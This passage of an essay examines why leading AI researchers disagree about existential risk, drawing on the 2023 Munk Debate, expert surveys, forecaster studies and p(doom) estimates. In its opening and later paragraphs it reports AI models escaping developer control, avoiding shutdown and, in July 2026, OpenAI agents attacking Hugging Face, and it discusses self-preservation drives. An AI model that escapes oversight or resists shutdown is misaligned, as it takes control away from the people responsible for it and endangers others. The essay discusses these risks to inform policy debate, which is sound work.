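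Dario Amodei called for a more general slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Outside evaluators might have recognised the warning signs in May if they had had access to the right records and someone had been required to listen to them.

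In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in August. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, quotes Lieu as saying that the bill addresses models that have "gone rogue", with the Hugging Face incident as an example. A legal duty to be able to shut a model down would help while the developer still controls the computers it runs on, but not if nobody notices that the model has escaped. In July, OpenAI took eight days to notice an escape.

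A company that pauses alone also gives its competitors time to catch up. OpenAI said its August pause had caused significant costs and delays, and it expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of a dangerous type at once, whoever owns it, but no authority can yet do the same with AI models worldwide. The time to correct mistakes therefore depends partly on the least careful developer.

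## Why leading researchers disagree

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio followed the same incidents in 2026, yet they disagree about whether even a careful developer could keep a human-level machine under control. Hinton saw the Hugging Face break-in as part of a dangerous trend, while LeCun saw it as bad engineering. They had the same evidence, so their disagreement must have another source.

### The Munk Debate

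Bengio and LeCun debated publicly in Toronto on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", meaning one that could end human civilisation or permanently damage it. Bengio spoke for the motion with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell.

Tegmark told The Hub (2023) that AI could wipe people out in three ways. A machine might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, much as people drove species extinct by clearing forests for money. A murderer might order an obedient machine to kill as many people as possible. Or competition might push companies, armies and governments into what Kulveit and colleagues later called gradual disempowerment.

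Bengio said he had long expected superhuman AI to be far off but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He now thought it might take five to 20 years. This comes from a summary by Karl von Wendt, who openly sides with Bengio (*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 2023).

LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He told The Hub that people would not build human-level AI if they could not make it safe, and cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s as promising ideas that people dropped because of the danger. The rocket is a doubtful example, because the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space did much to end the project. The example supports the case for AI treaties at least as well as the case for trusting developers to stop by themselves.

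Mitchell called the threat science fiction. She expected machines to remain below human level for a long time, thought a superintelligent one would understand what people really wanted, and said that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. LeCun, the other opponent of the motion, disagreed with her about the timing. He thought superhuman machines were possible in the foreseeable future and that people would control them.

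LeCun and Bengio were also partly answering different questions. LeCun assumed that people would do future safety work when he judged the risk, while Bengio wanted people to recognise the risk so that they would do that work.

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Afterwards the figures were 64 and 36, so the organisers declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners. The result means very little, because the voting system broke down at the end, people voted later by email, and von Wendt says nobody knows how many did. If 500 people had voted each time, chance alone would typically have moved the result by about three points.

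Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change, which would be the same if 20 per cent had moved one way and 17 per cent the other. Still, the totals hardly moved after two hours of debate among four eminent scientists, although 92 per cent of the audience had said beforehand that they might change their minds.

### Tools and agents

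In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements. "P(doom)" is researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four short texts about AI, and rated the statements again.

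The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

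Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The study's abstract says only 21 per cent had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Among those who knew the idea, 29 per cent expected AI systems to remain tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

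People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but only weakly so. The correlation was −0.23, which means differences in familiarity account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's short texts, one of them by Russell, didn't change opinions enough for the study to detect a clear effect.

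The average ratings of the different professions also count against Field's explanation.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

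The groups nearly agree on the first statement, which suggests that ignorance of instrumental convergence is not the main problem. They differ much more about whether existing methods will work, how soon AGI will arrive, and whether an off switch would be enough. The comparison is rough because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, many from a fellowship that Field also attended.

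In any case, Field's explanation can't apply to LeCun, who argued about instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019.

The two clusters also make the profession look more divided than it is. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate those risks. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

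A much larger survey found the same mixture of hope and worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, surveyed by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023. About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Among all respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on how the question was worded. LeCun's near-certainty that AI won't destroy humanity is therefore unusual even among optimists.

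### Forecasters who argued for weeks

Field's respondents spent only a few minutes reading. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about the danger spend eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments and looking for the questions that divided them. The worried participants were experts on AI and related risks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

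At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent among the worried participants and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

The researchers also asked which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning whether evaluators had found this would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. So it isn't surprising that the July 2026 incident did not settle the argument between Hinton and LeCun.

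The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction or a severe decline in population or well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could cause serious harm. Many of the sceptics thought powerful AI could do harm, but expected it to arrive later or change the world more slowly, which would leave people more time to respond.

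### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

In May 2023, Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did.

Hinton gave his reasons in an interview with MIT Technology Review that month. The largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, but GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. He concluded that such networks might have a better way of learning than the brain does. Copies of a model can also share what they learn. If 10,000 copies each study something different, they can combine the changes to their connections, and every copy then knows all of it. People have to explain things to each other, which is much slower.

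The first reason is weaker than the second. GPT-4's greater knowledge comes partly from training on far more text than a person reads, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4 learns more from each page. But the advantage of sharing would remain even if each copy learned less efficiently than a person.

Bengio found the change harder emotionally. He told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" when he looked back on his life's work, because he could no longer be sure where it was leading. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026) that his new research on safe design had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". But he still warns of danger, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports him saying that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity within ten years. The two statements are compatible, because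 he can think that a safe design exists and still fear that companies will build something else.

In a podcast debate with Mitchell in February 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Russell defended the motion that "the quest for true AI" was one of the great existential risks of the time, according to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) from CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley. His argument doesn't depend on which kind of machine reaches human level first.

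### Why the same systems did not move LeCun

LeCun told The Hub that Hinton, an old friend he had worked with in Toronto in the 1980s, had gone through "some sort of epiphany". He said Hinton had suddenly realised that human-level AI might be 20 years away instead of 50 or 100, and had begun to think about consequences that LeCun and others had considered long before.

LeCun also said that researchers had been less surprised than the public. The important advances behind chatbots had come two or three years before ChatGPT, which turned them into a product that anyone could try. That explains why LeCun was calm, but it doesn't show that Hinton and Bengio were wrong to be surprised, because as researchers they knew about the same advances.

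The main reason is that LeCun thought language models were the wrong kind of machine. In 2023 he expected them to disappear within five years, replaced by systems that could reason and plan and were easier to control. His deadline is in 2028, but by late 2026 language models still received most of the industry's money. He also said in 2023 that it was hard enough to keep a leading AI system running for an hour without a crash. By July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together for hours before attacking Hugging Face. These developments should have made LeCun less sure that language models won't reach human level, though they don't prove that the models will.

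LeCun also thought he knew how to build a safe machine. He told The Hub that nobody had built his design, so "we don't know if it works", but a moment later said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." Bengio became more hopeful once he had his own design. Each man's confidence rises with his belief that he has a solution, but neither has yet tested his solution on a machine anywhere near human level.

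### What the disagreement depends on

Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "human level". When The Hub mentioned LeCun's view that existing systems were like a rat's brain, Tegmark answered that rats can't translate English into Chinese. Both comparisons are fair, since LeCun had the physical world in mind and Tegmark was thinking of language. Agreeing on a definition would end many quarrels about how close AI is to human level, but it wouldn't settle whether people could control a human-level machine.

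Differences about timing also explain much less of the disagreement between Bengio and LeCun than of the one between Bengio and Mitchell. Digital Watch summarised LeCun's view in 2025 as human-level AI within perhaps five to ten years, which is close to what Bengio said in Toronto, although LeCun's own words in the talk were more cautious.

The choice of method matters a great deal to LeCun. Brown University reported that he told an audience in 2026 that it was "complete BS" for an industry to bet hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human level. But he also told The Hub that these models are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if they reached human level. On that point he agrees with Hinton and Bengio. If language models do lead to human-level AI, LeCun's view implies that people should worry.

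This is probably the largest cause of the disagreement between LeCun and the other two laureates, but not the only one. Russell's objection applies to any planner with a fixed objective, including the one LeCun wants to build. Even if everyone agreed that language models were a dead end, Russell and LeCun would still disagree about whether engineers could write good enough guardrails.

That disagreement stems from another about whether theory or engineering should come first. Field quotes the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes people who start from the problems of existing systems from people who think about very advanced machines in the abstract. LeCun takes the engineering side. In a 2017 dispute about whether machine learning had become a kind of alchemy, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics.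 He also recalled that researchers had neglected neural networks for years, despite good results, because there was no satisfying theory of them.

LeCun's experience gives him a good reason to distrust theoretical objections. But Hinton and Bengio also kept working on neural networks when the approach was out of fashion, and they drew a different conclusion about safety. The steam engine is an imperfect example too, because exploding boilers killed thousands of people before engineers and governments made them safe. Learning from accidents eventually worked because each explosion did only local damage, but the damage from a serious AI accident might spread further.

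### Who has to prove what

Fortune (2023) reported that LeCun had compared demanding proof that human-level AI is safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He also objected to rules that would keep research "under lock and key". Tegmark thought that people who build powerful machines should have to show that they can control them.

The turbojet comparison is reasonable for early research. But the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, so people could already have asked useful questions about his design. LeCun has published a design too, and critics such as Byrnes have asked what its guardrails would measure. Nobody had to prove in 1930 that jets were safe, but jets weren't carrying paying passengers then.

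Hinton wants companies to show that a product is safe before they release it. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports that he wants the government to have independent evaluators test AI models, and that American lawmakers responded well when he compared this to the approval of new medicines. He thinks regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. LeCun accepts official approval for medical AI, so the two men disagree mainly about general-purpose systems and research.

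A person who says the chance of disaster is near zero and a person who says it is 50 per cent both need reasons, because both are making claims about the future. The evidence of safety required before a system is allowed can sensibly grow with the harm it could do. A student with a small model on a laptop shouldn't need a permit, but a company that connects a much more capable system to the internet should have some evidence that it will operate safely.

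### How much a small chance should count

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses at the probability of catastrophe, which range from zero for LeCun to almost 100 per cent for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It lists Hinton at about 50 per cent, though he has also given 10 to 20 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that no standard method exists for calculating such numbers, so they mostly reflect how worried each person is.

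The same estimate can also cover very different levels of risk. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the probability below 1 per cent. In Toronto, LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at about one in 100 million. Both one in 100 million and 0.9 per cent are below 1 per cent, but the first means 80 expected deaths and the second means 72 million.

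LeCun and Hinton's probabilities are so far apart that they would disagree about policy even if they had the same attitude to small risks. That attitude matters more for people whose estimates fall in between. The sceptical forecasters' 0.12 per cent would mean almost ten million expected deaths. Someone who takes that figure seriously could support much of the same safety research as the worried group, while someone who thinks a guess that small is mostly noise might ignore it. Ignoring it seems a mistake when the research is cheap, but a guess of 0.12 per cent is a poor basis for stopping a whole industry.

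### Charges of motive

LeCun often explains the other side's views by its interests. In 2026 he told people not to listen to the heads of AI companies because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", Fortune (2026) reported. But he also told Forlini that Amodei's and Altman's warnings that AI could kill everyone are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If so, a wish to sell products is a poor explanation for the warnings.

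Another of LeCun's explanations is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he worries about this more than about extinction. This concern is also behind his dispute with Amodei over open models. It is reasonable, because a large company could easily afford safety tests costing millions of dollars, but they could ruin a start-up.

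LeCun also blames ideology. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. He called the movement "super toxic" and said that people who work on AI safety usually have an agenda. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, though several of Anthropic's founders have sympathised with the movement.

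The Decoder reports that LeCun, while still at Meta, offered two explanations for why Amodei warned about AGI and kept working on it. LeCun thought Amodei was either dishonest or morally corrupt, or else had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that only he was enlightened enough to have such technology. Anthropic's explanation is that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have cautious companies at the front. That argument may be wrong and is certainly convenient for Anthropic, but an honest and fairly modest person could believe it. By October 2026 LeCun was calling Amodei "deluded" and "crazy" but also honest, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*.

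The same charges can be made against LeCun. In 2023, Von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came with his job at Meta. LeCun has since left Meta and is still as optimistic, which makes that explanation less likely. But Perfil points out that he now competes with the companies he criticises. His investors are betting that language models will not be enough. Bengio's LawZero also depends on donors who think AI is dangerous. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely, so he is harder to accuse of commercial interest, though critics could still say he enjoys the attention.

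If every side has a motive, motives can't show which side is right. A dentist earns money by filling teeth, but the patient can look for the cavity on the X-ray. Readers can likewise check the calculation about the coffee robot, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on who did it. Motives matter more when others can't check a claim. If a company says that its unpublished tests found no danger, readers have to trust it, and its interests are a good reason to ask for outside evaluators. Motives also matter more when someone guesses the probability of doom without giving any reasoning that others can check.

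### Where the four agree and differ

Despite their public quarrels, LeCun, Bengio, Hinton and Russell all expect large benefits from AI if people can control it, and none of them thinks a machine will want power merely because it is intelligent. Hinton even accepts part of the argument Mitchell made in Toronto. In an example Ma reports, he says that a moderately intelligent machine that has to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that this wasn't what people meant. He still thinks the smarter machine might take control because that would be the easiest way to get things done.

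| Claim | LeCun | Bengio | Hinton | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines are possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence alone brings a wish to dominate | No | No | No | No |
| A machine may seek control as a means to another goal | Only if its designers leave out safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its objective is fixed and incomplete |
| Language models could lead to human-level AI | Doubtful, and slow at best | Yes, possibly soon | Yes, possibly soon | His argument applies to any method |
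| Best route to safety | Planning within guardrails | A predictor without goals, before any agent | Machines that care about people | Machines that are unsure what people want |
| People can stay in charge of much smarter machines | Yes, as managers of clever assistants | Not if companies keep building agents as they do now | Only if the machines care about people | Yes, if the machines have a reason to accept correction |
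| Engineers can fix faults as they appear | Yes | Too risky for powerful agents | Too risky for machines smarter than people | Not if the machine resists correction |
| Governments should require safety tests of powerful general-purpose AI | No, but yes for uses such as medicine | Yes | Yes, by independent evaluators | Yes |
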